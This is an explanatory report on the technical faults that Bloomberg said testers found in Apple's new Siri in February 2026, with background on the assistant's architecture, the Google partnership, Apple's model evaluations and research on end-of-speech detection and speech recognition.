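# Technical problems found in testing the new Siri, February 2026

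## What Bloomberg reported and what the new Siri was meant to do

On 11 February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, had run into trouble in testing. Apple had planned to release it in March as part of iOS 26.4, an update to the iPhone's operating system. According to Bloomberg's sources, the company was now working to spread the new abilities over later updates, which could mean waiting for iOS 26.5 in May or iOS 27 in September. The new Siri was already late, as Apple had first shown it in June 2024 and had meant to deliver all of it by early 2025. It was meant to search a user's own messages and mail, work with whatever was on the screen, and carry out tasks inside apps.

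Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, in *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*, which The Edge Singapore reprinted in full, reported these faults:

- Siri did not always process requests properly.
- It could take too long to handle them.
- Testers ran into "accuracy issues".
- A bug made Siri cut people off when they spoke too quickly.
- Siri had trouble with complex requests that need longer processing.
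- It sometimes fell back on ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that Apple had already connected to Siri, even for requests that Apple's own technology should have been able to handle.
- The new commands for controlling apps by voice partly worked, but not reliably in all cases.

These are probably fewer than seven separate faults. Complex requests that need long processing are also slow, and a failure to process requests properly could include almost any of the other problems on the list. Only the cutting-off problem is described specifically enough to suggest a single defect. Gurman attributed the first two complaints to people familiar with the matter and the last to Apple employees who were testing iOS 26.5, but he gave no source for the remarks about ChatGPT and complex requests.

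The reported problems were in unreleased builds of iOS 26.4 and 26.5 that contained the new Siri (from here on, the February test versions). Gurman's sources asked him not to name them because the discussions were private, and an Apple spokesperson declined to comment. He gave no error rates or timings. Readers cannot tell whether "too long" meant three seconds or thirty, how many requests out of a hundred went wrong, or whether the old Siri would have done better on the same requests. The closest he came to measuring severity was when he wrote that internal versions in late 2025 were so sluggish that people working on them expected a delay of months.

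Gurman said the search through a user's personal data was especially likely to be delayed. Internal builds of iOS 26.5 had a switch that let employees turn on a "preview" of this feature, which suggested to him that Apple was considering releasing it with a warning that it was unfinished. He said Apple's strict stance on privacy may be one reason the work was taking longer, and reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had told staff that the data in a question to an AI model must stay private. Gurman did not report that any search had exposed anyone's data, and his example was a search of old text messages, not of Mail.

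He also did not name a technical cause for the other faults. He mentioned that Apple was bringing technology from Google's Gemini models into its own, and some later coverage treated this as the cause. heise's *Apple comments on renewed Siri delay*, a German news report, attributed the new problems "presumably" to the Gemini integration, but this was a guess. Bloomberg's story describes only symptoms, so the causes have to be inferred from how such an assistant works.

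### What Apple had promised

Apple (2024) announced the new Siri on 10 June 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Some of the Siri improvements were modest, such as letting users type requests instead of speaking them. The ambitious part was that Siri would use the user's own data to answer questions and carry out tasks. If a friend texted a new address, the user could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card without having to read it out. A user could ask Siri to send Malia the photos from Saturday's barbecue, and Siri would find and send them. If asked when Mom's flight was landing, Siri would find the flight in the user's data and check it against live flight tracking.

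Another of Apple's examples was the request "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended". Siri would find and play the episode without the user having to remember whether Jamie had mentioned it in a text or an email. To explain the feature most at risk in February, Gurman gave a slightly narrower example in which the user asks Siri to search old text messages for a podcast that a friend shared and play it immediately.

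The request contains no title, date or link, and it does not specify which app to search. A person with Jamie's messages open could manage it in a minute, but software has to work out that "that podcast" refers to something in a conversation, find the conversation, recognise the podcast in it and then operate a different app.

Gurman's other example requires Siri to do even more. The user gives one spoken command, and Siri finds a photo, edits it and sends it to a contact. To do this, Siri relies on app intents, Apple's system for apps to declare the actions Siri can run.

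### How such an assistant works

The new Siri is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. Engineers trained it on huge amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicted well how a text continues. Given a prompt, the model calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

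This makes the model good at loosely worded requests. "Put on that thing Jamie was going on about" shares few words with Apple's example, yet a capable model can treat the two as the same request. But each new piece of the reply needs another run through the network, so long replies take longer than short ones. A likely continuation also isn't always true, so the model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

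The model also has no information about Jamie. Its training text did not include this user's messages, and Apple does not want it to. Gurman reported that Federighi told staff the company relies on licensed and synthetic data instead of material taken directly from users. Personal context is the term for information about a particular person that is available to the assistant from messages, mail, calendar, files and other data on the device. Gizmodo described it as access that users can grant to their calendar and emails so that Siri can complete tasks for them. In systems of this kind, other software usually looks up the few items that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt for that one request. Including everything is rarely practical, because years of messages would make the prompt enormous and slow to process, and most of them would have nothing to do with podcasts.

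A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a messaging app or play a podcast. Engineers get around this with tool calls. They give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the details it requires. When a user's request needs a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format, equivalent to "search messages; sender: Jamie; topic: podcast". Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) similarly described the promised Siri as a system that would get information from applications and then act on the user's behalf.

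Apple has not published a step-by-step account of how the February test versions handled a request. Going by how assistants with tool calls generally work, the podcast request would run roughly like this:

1. The phone turns the user's speech into text and judges when the user has finished speaking.
2. Software builds a prompt from that text, some standing instructions and the list of tools.
3. The model writes a tool call for a search of Jamie's messages.
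4. The search software returns a few candidates. One might contain a link to an episode, and another might be a remark about a show with no link.
5. The model picks the likeliest candidate and writes a second tool call, which tells the podcast app what to play.
6. The app starts the episode or returns an error, and Siri tells the user what happened.

If the wrong episode starts to play, the phone may have transcribed "Jamie" as "Amy". The search may have missed the right message because Jamie used a nickname for the show. The model may have picked the older of two podcasts Jamie recommended. Or every earlier step may have worked, and the podcast app opened the wrong episode. All of these look the same to a tester, who could fairly describe any of them as "accuracy issues". Slowness is just as hard to trace from outside, because the user waits for all the steps together, including at least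 two separate rounds with the model.

heise's *New Siri not in iOS 26.4 after all?*, a German summary of Bloomberg's story, notes that ChatGPT has no access to the data inside the phone. If Siri handed it the podcast request, ChatGPT would have no messages from Jamie to search. Under the design Apple announced in 2024, Siri also had to ask the user's permission before sending ChatGPT a question, so a needless handover could add a step for the user and still not produce the answer.

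When it announced the finished product in June 2026, Apple (2026) described language models that run partly on the device and partly on its own servers, and a "system orchestrator" that uses two resources on the device, the Spotlight search index and what Apple calls the App Toolbox. These parts correspond fairly well to the model, the search and the tools in the outline above. But this was the design of the Siri that Apple released, and Bloomberg's sources were testing earlier builds.

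### From the first delay to the release

Apple had already missed one deadline before the trouble in February 2026. According to TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025), Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy gave the blogger John Gruber a statement about the promised features on 7 March 2025. In the statement, which TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* quotes in full, Apple said the features would take "longer than we thought" and arrive "in the coming year". That June, at Apple's annual developer conference, Federighi said the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar". Michael Liedtke reported for the Associated Press in *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI* (2025) that the company now indicated 2026 at the earliest.

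Apple never narrowed that down publicly. March 2026 was an internal target, which Gurman said still stood in January. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported on 9 March that Apple had planned to release a home display that month, when it hoped the new Siri would be ready, but had postponed it until later in the year. The display needed the new Siri for its interface. This fits the February story, but it comes from the same news organisation and also relies on unnamed sources.

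Apple's own reply to the February report was brief. On 12 February its shares fell 5%, and the television channel CNBC contributed the only new statement from the company. MacDailyNews' *Apple says new LLM Siri is still on track to launch* (2026) quotes the sentence by CNBC's reporter Jennifer Elias: "Apple told CNBC it is still on track to launch in 2026." (Elias tied the fall in the shares to regulatory scrutiny of Apple's news app as well as to Siri, so it is a poor gauge of how seriously investors took the testing problems.)

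9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri* points out that Apple had been promising 2026 all along, and that by repeating the promise it neither confirmed nor disputed that the work was behind its internal schedule, though the sentence is easy to misread as a denial. The report in heise added that iOS 27, probably due in September, would still count as 2026. Bloomberg and Apple could therefore both be right, and both were right about the dates.

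Apple released iOS 26.4 on 24 March. The Washington Times (2026) said that readers hoping for the new Siri would have to keep waiting, and that the main addition was a feature that uses AI to make playlists from a written description. The other changes listed in Apple's *About iOS 26 Updates* include concert listings in Apple Music, eight new emoji and better accuracy for fast typing. iOS 26.5 followed in May, with a new wallpaper and encrypted texting between iPhones and Android phones. Apple's entries for the two updates don't mention the new Siri, a "preview" of personal-data search or the AI web search tool that Gurman had reported in test builds of both. By then, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.5 Features* (2026), Apple was holding the Siri features for iOS 27.

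The public record confirms the delay, the part of Bloomberg's story that outsiders could check. It does not show whether Siri was cutting off fast talkers in February, or how often.

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced the assistant again as Siri AI and made it available to developers the same day. In the Fortune article *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) described its understanding of personal context and of what apps can do as delivering the improvements promised in 2024. Apple's examples were similar to the one about Jamie's podcast. Siri AI could find a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It could also do things that Apple had not promised in 2024, such as keep past conversations in its own app. In February Gurman had described this kind of Siri, closer to a chatbot, as a further project for iOS 27, in addition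 to the features that were then having problems. Siri AI is therefore more than the February test versions with the bugs fixed, and faults that testers find in it now may not be ones that Bloomberg's sources encountered.

Apple (2026) released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026 and began to roll out Siri AI with it. That was about six months after the internal target and 27 months after the first announcement, and Apple still labelled the assistant a beta, meaning users could try it before Apple considered it finished. It worked only in English at first. Apple had already warned that it would not be available for the time being on iPhones and iPads in the European Union or on any device in China. Elsewhere, users needed an iPhone 15 Pro or a newer model and had to join a waitlist, according to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026).

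## How the new Siri was built and rebuilt

The Siri that Apple released in September 2026 was at least its second attempt at the design. The first attempt added a language model to the old Siri. Apple gave that up in 2025 and began moving the whole assistant to a new architecture. Going by the dates, the February test versions came after that decision, so Apple had probably already dropped the design that had the best-documented engineering problem in Siri's recent history.

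### Two designs and one request

Older voice assistants such as the original Siri work from a list of commands. Engineers write code in advance for each one, such as setting an alarm, sending a message or starting a song. When a user speaks, software matches the sentence to a command and picks out details such as a time or a name. This is quick and predictable, but it fails when the user asks for something that isn't on the list or phrases a request in a way the engineers didn't expect.

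According to *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI* (Gurman and Bennett, 2025), Apple more or less left Siri's existing commands alone and added a language model alongside them. The article's sources said the company had in effect split Siri's infrastructure in half. Old code ran existing features such as alarms, and new code ran requests that draw on personal data. Apple considered the split necessary to release the new features as soon as possible.

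Suppose a user of this split Siri says, "Wake me two hours before Mom's flight lands," which requires both an alarm and personal data. Software has to decide whether to send the request to the old code or the language model. Because it starts like an alarm command, it might go to the old code, which finds "two hours" and sets an alarm for two hours from now. If it goes to the language model, the model can search the user's mail, find that the flight lands at 9:10 and work out that the alarm should ring at 7:10. The model then has to pass that time to the old alarm code in exactly the form the code accepts, and the date or time zone can get lost. If the user then says, "Make it half an hour earlier," the request sounds like an ordinary alarm command, so it may go to the old code, which has no record of the flight and may change the wrong alarm.

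Employees told Gurman and Bennett that individual features might look good on their own but began to fail once the code was merged and they could be tested together. Former Apple executives gave the Financial Times a similar explanation, in a passage that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes. They said that combining language models with Siri's existing technology had led to bugs, which competitors such as OpenAI avoided by building their voice assistants from scratch.

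In an assistant built around the model from the start, one system interprets the whole conversation. Apple explained its version to reporters at a technical talk in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026), speech recognition first turns the request into text. The system orchestrator, Apple's coordinating software, then builds a prompt and decides whether to send it to a model on the device or one on a server. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes Federighi as saying that the orchestrator draws on the search index, the App Toolbox and whatever is on the screen. For current events, it uses Apple's own World Knowledge Service.

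In this design, a model would receive the full flight request, search for the landing time and then call the alarm tool. When the user asked for an earlier alarm, the model's prompt would still include the first exchange.

This can still go wrong if the model fills in a tool call incorrectly or the orchestrator chooses a model that is too weak for the request. If simple commands also go through a language model, ones that always worked, such as setting an alarm, can occasionally fail.

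The new design also doesn't seem to depend on one particular model. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that a code researcher known as "pdfu" had found software in iOS 27 that lets Siri's architecture work with other companies' models, apparently at a surprisingly deep level. One mechanism lets Claude, Anthropic's assistant, appear as a Siri extension, as ChatGPT already does. If Apple can change the model and keep the software around it, a fault in that software could remain after a switch to a better model.

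### What Apple said about the version it dropped

In June 2025, Federighi explained the delay in a joint interview with two technology sites. In TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025), he described two versions of Siri's architecture. The first was working shortly before the June 2024 announcement, and Apple thought it could release this version by December or, failing that, by spring. Its engineers spent months improving search and getting Siri to work with more app intents, but they could not reach the quality customers expected. In spring 2025, Apple decided to move to the second version, which Federighi called "a deeper end-to-end architecture". He said the second version was also working inside the company by June 2025, but not yet well enough for Apple to announce a date.

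He also defended the 2024 demonstration, saying Apple had filmed "real working software, with a real large language model", according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025). Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, denied that it was only "demoware".

At a staff meeting that August, Federighi called the first approach a "hybrid architecture". According to iClarified, he said it would have merged Siri's existing system with large language models, and that Apple had since moved all of Siri's functions to a new architecture.

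Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, described the rebuild again at the June 2026 talk, and 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes him in full. He said that "last year" Apple had built a first version, "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri", that let the old assistant make tool calls. It worked, but the team did not feel it delivered the experience they wanted. They also had a design that needed much more extensive changes, and they chose it. Apple "tore it to the ground" and rebuilt Siri on the new models.

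Both executives and Bloomberg's sources say the first version of the new Siri added new technology to the old one and was not good enough to release. They agree that patching it further was the wrong approach, but differ on how well it worked and how much of it Apple kept.

Rockwell said "we had it working". Executives told Gurman and Bennett that when Federighi tried a beta of iOS 18.4 on his own phone, weeks before its planned release in April 2025, he was shocked to find that many of the advertised features didn't work, including finding a driver's licence number by voice. Another Bloomberg report, quoted by 9to5Mac, described engineers racing to fix "a rash of bugs", and some people in Apple's AI team thought the company might scrap the features. These accounts can all be true if "working" means that Siri could complete some requests some of the time. A company can film a demonstration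 of such a system by choosing the requests and repeating failed takes, but someone using the phone every day would encounter the failures.

Federighi and Rockwell gave conflicting accounts of how much of the first architecture Apple kept. In 2025, when asked whether the second architecture was a wholesale rebuild, Federighi told TechRadar it was not, because the first was "sort of half" of the second and Apple was extending that half across all of Siri. A year later, Rockwell described the old work as having been demolished. Apple may have replaced more of it after Federighi spoke, or Rockwell may have been exaggerating at a product launch, but no public account of the code shows how much was kept.

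Rockwell was probably talking about the same first version as Federighi, the hybrid. His story closely follows the one Federighi had told a year earlier, and "last year" fits the switch in spring 2025. But this is not certain, because his description would also fit the Siri planned for iOS 26.4, which kept the existing interface and was supposed to add the features from 2024.

If so, neither man has explained the faults of February 2026, because the new architecture already existed by then. In August 2025 Federighi had told staff that the "end-to-end revamp" had "given us the results we needed". Neowin's *Some people testing iOS 26.4 are 'concerned' about Siri, says report* (2025) relayed Gurman's report that some employees were worried about the new Siri's performance about six months before its expected release, but gave no detail of what was wrong. The sluggish internal versions of late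 2025 followed. Replacing the hybrid therefore did not by itself make Siri good enough to release, and the joins between old and new code are at best an unproven explanation for what testers saw in February.

### Linwood and Campo

The February test versions used an architecture code-named Linwood. Gurman called it "entirely new" and wrote that its software would rely on Apple Foundation Models (AFM), Apple's own models, which were then incorporating technology from Google's Gemini team. He did not describe the architecture's parts or explain how it handled a request.

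Earlier reports used the name Linwood differently. In August 2025, according to the Bloomberg report that 9to5Mac (2025) quotes, Apple was developing two versions of the new Siri and comparing them. Linwood ran on Apple's own models, and Glenwood ran on outside technology. Google had already started training a model that could run on Apple's servers. Later that year, Gizmodo's *Apple Will Reportedly Rent Siri a New Brain from Google* used the name Linwood for the upgrade with Google's model. The Decoder used both names for the same Siri. Apple may have kept the Linwood project and changed its model, but that is a guess. The name alone does not identify the model that made the mistakes in February.

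Gurman gave more detail about the model in January 2026, in passages quoted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026). The Siri planned for iOS 26.4 would use a Google-developed system that Apple called AFM version 10. It had 1.2 trillion parameters, the internal numbers adjusted in training, and would run on Apple's servers. A second project, then spelled Campos, would turn Siri into a chatbot in iOS 27. It would use version 11, a more capable model comparable to Google's Gemini 3, and Apple and Google were discussing whether to run it on Google's servers.

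Gurman later shortened "Campos" to "Campo", as iDrop News' *Siri’s Next Act* points out. MacRumors' *A Siri Chatbot is Coming in iOS 27* (2026) summarised his January report that Apple was testing the chatbot as a separate app but did not intend to offer it as one. By 24 March the plan had changed. Thurrott's *Apple to Unveil the New Siri at WWDC 2026 in June* (2026) relayed his report that Apple now planned a separate app, which would look like Messages and store past conversations. Thurrott's article gives Campo as the name of the app.

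No available source shows which of these projects became Siri AI, and Apple uses neither code name in its descriptions of the finished assistant. The features and timing suggest Campo, because Siri AI has the app, saved conversations and back-and-forth chat, and it arrived in iOS 27 after a June announcement. But Siri AI also searches personal data and controls apps, features that were due in iOS 26.4. Apple could have put a Campo interface on top of much of Linwood, or rewritten most of it.

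The reported technical plans don't settle the question either. Apple calls its released models the third generation, and has not said how that numbering relates to versions 10 and 11. In January, Gurman thought the chatbot might run on Google's own chips, known as TPUs. Apple trained the new models on TPUs, but the one it runs in Google's data centres uses Nvidia chips.

Federighi still resisted the word "chatbot". In Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026), he called Siri "an integral but conversational tool" rather than a separate place where people go to chat.

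### What Google supplied

Apple and Google announced their agreement on 12 January 2026. In a joint statement (Google, 2026), they described a multiyear collaboration in which the next Apple Foundation Models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology, and would help run "a more personalized Siri coming this year". The companies did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cited an earlier Bloomberg report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

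Before the announcement, The Decoder summarised a Bloomberg report on what Apple wanted from the deal. Google's model would handle "summarizer and planner" functions, which meant gathering and condensing information and organising complex tasks. It had 1.2 trillion parameters, eight times as many as the 150-billion-parameter model Apple was using on its servers. A larger model can be better at this work, but it won't necessarily choose the right tool or finish a task.

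Google had begun training a model for Apple by August 2025, so the engineering work to add Gemini to Siri may have started months before the January date, which was only a few weeks before the tests went wrong. It is not publicly known when Apple first put that model into a test version of Siri.

In June, Federighi told reporters that the amount of Google Assistant in Siri was "none". Apple did not use the Gemini app, the models that Google offers its own customers, or Google Search as a source of knowledge. But according to TechRadar, a diagram he showed labeled all the new models as developed jointly by the two companies, and most of the software above them as Apple's alone.

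Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Google's best Gemini models. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* identifies this as distillation, a method in which engineers train one model on answers from a stronger one. A smaller model trained this way can pick up much of the stronger model's skill, but also its mistakes. All Subramanya said about the fifth and most capable model was that its quality was similar to that of Google's best, which leaves open how closely it is related to Gemini.

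### The five models in Siri AI

Apple published an overview of this third generation of models in June 2026. It gives sizes for the two that run on the user's device but not for the three that run on servers.

| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | On the device | General text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion in use at a time | On newer devices | More expressive voices, more accurate dictation and other on-device requests |
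| AFM 3 Cloud | Not published | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Most server work, with an emphasis on speed |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not published | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not published | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that require the model to use tools |

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's server system, designed to handle AI requests without storing user data or making it visible to the company. Core Advanced can be much larger than Core because the phone keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the parts it needs for each request.

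Many phones that can run Siri AI cannot run Core Advanced. When Apple announced the assistant in June, the only iPhones it listed for Core Advanced were the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max. People with an iPhone 15 Pro or iPhone 16 get Siri AI without the new dictation or the expressive voices. Two reviewers testing the same version of iOS can therefore get different results, even before the orchestrator sends anything to a server.

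Subramanya told reporters that Apple tries to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the shortest wait. Apple has not published the rules for that choice. The podcast request requires Siri to search messages and then act in another app, so it seems suited to Cloud Pro, but a simple version might go to a smaller model.

### What Apple's comparisons measured

The same overview includes results from Apple's own tests, in which the company's graders compared answers from the new models with answers from the 2025 models. On general text prompts, they preferred AFM 3 Cloud 64.7% of the time and its predecessor 8.7% of the time, and presumably had no preference on the remaining 26.6%. They preferred the smaller AFM 3 Core by a narrower margin, 45.6% to 23.3%. On questions about images, they preferred AFM 3 Cloud 37.8% to 9.6%, and neither model came out ahead on more than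 half of the prompts.

This is good evidence that Apple's server model now writes better answers than it did a year earlier. But the 64.7% is not the share of requests that AFM 3 Cloud got right, because a model can win a comparison with a poor answer if the other answer is worse, and two perfect answers may end in a tie.

The graders also didn't judge everything a Siri user cares about. Apple lists instruction following, truthfulness and presentation among the main things they looked for in a response. It doesn't describe having the model search a phone's messages and then checking what happened in the podcast app. Graders could therefore rate "Here's the episode Jamie recommended" as a good reply even if the wrong episode played. The published results don't include response times either, so an answer that took far too long could still have won.

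Apple's older model was also a fairly weak baseline. Apple (2025) acknowledged in its overview that human graders rated its server model below OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already a year old. The 2026 overview gives no results against other companies' models. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a long review for MacStories, Viticci (2026) judged the new models to be "vastly behind" the best American ones on benchmarks. He still thought Siri AI had an advantage that no rival could match, because it is built into the phone and can use personal data and apps. An assistant with a weaker model can be more useful for finding Jamie's podcast if its search and app controls work.

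The most relevant figure Apple does not report is for tool use. It assigns demanding tool use to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, but the gains it reports for that model over AFM 3 Cloud are about 10% in overall satisfaction with text answers and 14% each in image understanding and mathematics. Apple did list tool use among the categories its graders covered in 2025. It also described how annotators prepared training data for the 2025 models. They gave requests to a system that used tools, reviewed each tool call, its result and the final response, and corrected the errors. A test of whole tasks could score the same kind of record and also check that the task was done, for example that an alarm was set or a message was sent.

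Apple says it evaluates every feature that uses its models, so it may well have such results for Siri. The feature results in the overview are for speech. Listeners rated the new voices 4.15 out of 5 and the old ones 3.87, and graders preferred the new dictation to the old by 44.7% to 17.6%. The dictation test included punctuation, layout and how well the text captured the speaker's meaning. Apple does not report how often Siri stopped listening before the speaker finished.

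## Requests misunderstood, cut off or sent to ChatGPT

In an older version of its speech software, Apple set a detector to cut off about 3% of ordinary users' requests, according to a paper by its researchers (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*). Apple has not said whether the February test versions used the same detector.

Before Siri can look for the podcast Jamie recommended, software has to detect that the user has finished speaking, transcribe and interpret the request, and choose a model or service to handle it. If the phone stops listening after "Play that podcast", Siri may resume whatever the user was playing yesterday. If Siri mistakes "Jamie" for "Amy", it may search the wrong person's messages and play her recommendation. If the request goes to ChatGPT, the user may get a few paragraphs about podcasts instead of hearing the one Jamie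 recommended.

### Judging when the user has finished

End-of-speech detection determines when a speaker has finished and work on the request can start. The simplest method is a timer that makes the phone stop listening after, say, 0.7 seconds without speech. A short timer cuts off people who pause to think, while a long one delays every answer.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Trade-off Was in the Labels*, give three cases that no single timer can handle. Someone reading out a phone number pauses between groups of digits. Someone who says "Stop!" has finished after one word and wants an instant reaction. Someone asking a long technical question pauses between clauses, often for longer than people normally wait before replying. When Li and Shi played recordings of ten-digit phone numbers, a half-second timer interrupted each number twice on average, and a one-second timer interrupted 0.74 times.

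*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) studied six Turkish video calls and found that half of the pauses within a person's turn lasted more than 0.5 seconds. A voice agent that used a timer to decide when someone had finished would have to wait 1.38 seconds before each reply to interrupt no more than 10% of those pauses. People probably pause less when giving Siri a short command, so the right wait for a phone may be shorter.

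Apple's older detector used more than a timer. For each short slice of sound, it estimated how likely it was that the user had finished, based on cues such as the length of the silence and the chance that the latest word was the last one. The phone stopped listening when this estimate passed a threshold. Engineers could raise the threshold to interrupt fewer people, but everyone then had to wait longer. Lea and colleagues measured the trade-off on 5,370 recordings from 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter:

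| Threshold tuned for | Requests cut off | Median wait after speech | Wait exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds | 1.27 seconds |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds | 2.75 seconds |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds | 3.17 seconds |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds | 3.84 seconds |

At the ordinary setting, the detector cut off 7 of the 41 people in more than half of their requests. A detector that does well on average can therefore be nearly useless for people whose speech differs from its training recordings.

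Newer detectors do better than timers but still make mistakes fairly often. In *Less can be More*, Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 10,000 stretches of speech from real English phone calls in fields such as banking and retail, and tested them on 5,000 more. They tried every combination of three inputs: the sound of the speech, its pitch and silences, and a running transcript. The best detector used only the first two. It triggered too early on 7.8% of the test recordings and failed to detect the end of another 5.2%. When it was right, its median delay was 0.4 seconds, mostly because its estimate that the speaker had finished had to stay above a threshold for 0.32 seconds.

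Adding the transcript raised the rate of early triggers to 10.7%. A detector that used only the transcript triggered too early 74.8% of the time, because a long turn contains many places where the sentence could have ended. For example, "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended" could have ended after "podcast".

Li and Shi argue nearly the opposite, that the words are what distinguish a pause from an ending. Their detector triggers only if the words so far form a complete thought and at least 0.3 seconds of silence have passed. A version also trained on dictation interrupted each phone number only 0.16 times on average. The two results can be reconciled because the systems used the words differently. Sharon and colleagues fed the transcript in continuously, so every complete phrase made their detector more likely to stop listening. Li and Shi's detector treats an incomplete phrase as a reason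 to keep listening, which Sharon and colleagues suggest as a next step for their own system.

### Why fast speech might cause a cut-off

The bug in Gurman's report is strange because cut-offs usually affect people who pause. In *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (2022), a user study of Amazon's Echo speakers, almost all the participants complained about cut-offs, which often came after a long gap between two words. People who speak quickly tend to leave shorter gaps, so a simple silence timer should interrupt them less often. The explanations below are inferences from how end-of-speech detectors work.

 

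The most likely cause of the cut-offs is a lag in the transcript. Speech recognition produces words slightly after the user says them, and it can fall further behind when the user speaks quickly. Some end-of-speech detectors treat the time since the last recognised word as a sign of silence, as the transcript part of Sharon and colleagues' system did. If Siri worked this way, its transcript could have stopped briefly at "Play that podcast" while the user was already saying "Jamie recommended". The detector would then have received a complete sentence followed by apparent silence.

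Alternatively, the detector may have adjusted to the speaker's pace. *Dynamic Speech Endpoint Detection with Regression Targets* (2022) argues that how quickly a detector stops listening should depend on how a person speaks. A detector that shortened its wait for fast talkers would usually suit them, but it would cut them off when they hesitated over a name.

Apple may also have trained the detector on too little fast speech, which would resemble the problem that Lea and colleagues found with stuttering. The missing words may instead have come at the start of the request. The Echo study also recorded cut-offs there, and someone who starts talking before the microphone is ready will lose the first word or two. A tester could narrow down the cause by playing Siri one recorded request at several speeds and noting where each transcript stops.

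A setting called Siri Pause Time offers a partial remedy by letting users make Siri wait longer for them to finish speaking. According to MacRumors, it has been available since iOS 16, and Engadget's *How to change Siri's voice*, a guide from the iOS 27 period, still lists it. The longer wait slows every answer, and it may not help if the fault is in the transcript or at the start of the recording.

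### Hearing the words and getting the meaning

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker intended. In an example from Lea and colleagues, a person who stutters said "Add apples to my grocery list", and the software transcribed it as "had had balls to my grocery list". The transcription has three errors against six intended words, so the word error rate is 50%.

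The measure treats all words alike. If a user says "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended", the transcripts "Play the podcast that Jamie recommended" and "Play that podcast that Amy recommended" each have one wrong word out of six, but only the second will send Siri to the wrong conversation. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mistakes in a German smartwatch assistant, which confused "Tassen" (cups) with "Tasten" (buttons).

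The software that interprets a transcript can correct for some speech recognition errors. For people with a severe stutter, Lea and colleagues found an average word error rate of 49.2%, but the assistant chose the wrong action for only 18.4% of requests. For example, "Balls to my grocery list" is still recognizable as a request to add something to a list. A language model should be good at this kind of correction, but it has few clues when the error produces another plausible name.

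One solution is to give the recogniser a list of names that are likely to come up. In Li and Shi's tests on recordings of company earnings calls, the software recognised 95.6% of names and similar terms with such hints, up from 66.7% without them. But when they trained a model only on hints that matched the speech and then gave it another user's profile, it wrote details from that profile up to 40% of the time. Training it on mismatched examples as well cut this to 0.8%. An assistant that takes hints from a user's contacts could make the same kind of mistake and write a frequent contact's name in place of a rarer one.

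Siri can also recognize every word correctly and still misunderstand the request. A user might say, "Play the podcast Jamie recommended, no, the one Amy did," and Siri might act on the first half. "That podcast" could also refer to either of two shows mentioned in the same conversation. Schneider and colleagues cite research showing that in such cases language models often assume an intention without saying so, or ask a question too general to help. When Siri acts on a wrong assumption, the result looks to the user just like a misheard name. A simple check is to type the request, which bypasses the microphone and speech recognition. If the typed version also fails, the cause is probably in a later step.

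### Choosing what should answer

Once Siri has the words of a request, software routes it by choosing what will handle it. A small model on the phone might be enough to shorten a note, while a server model suits a request with several steps. Setting a timer needs an app action, which a model may call or simpler software may run directly. Siri can also pass a question to an outside service such as ChatGPT. According to 9to5Mac, Federighi said the orchestrator contacts the server models for "a more sophisticated question".

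It is hard to tell how difficult a question is before trying to answer it. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations on 800 questions. None did better than picking at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and one was more than 10 percentage points worse. On a scale where 1 means harder questions always went to stronger models, no router scored above 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all questions from the same source to one model, whatever the difficulty. These routers exist mainly to save money. Apple's has a different purpose, but it also has to judge a request from its wording.

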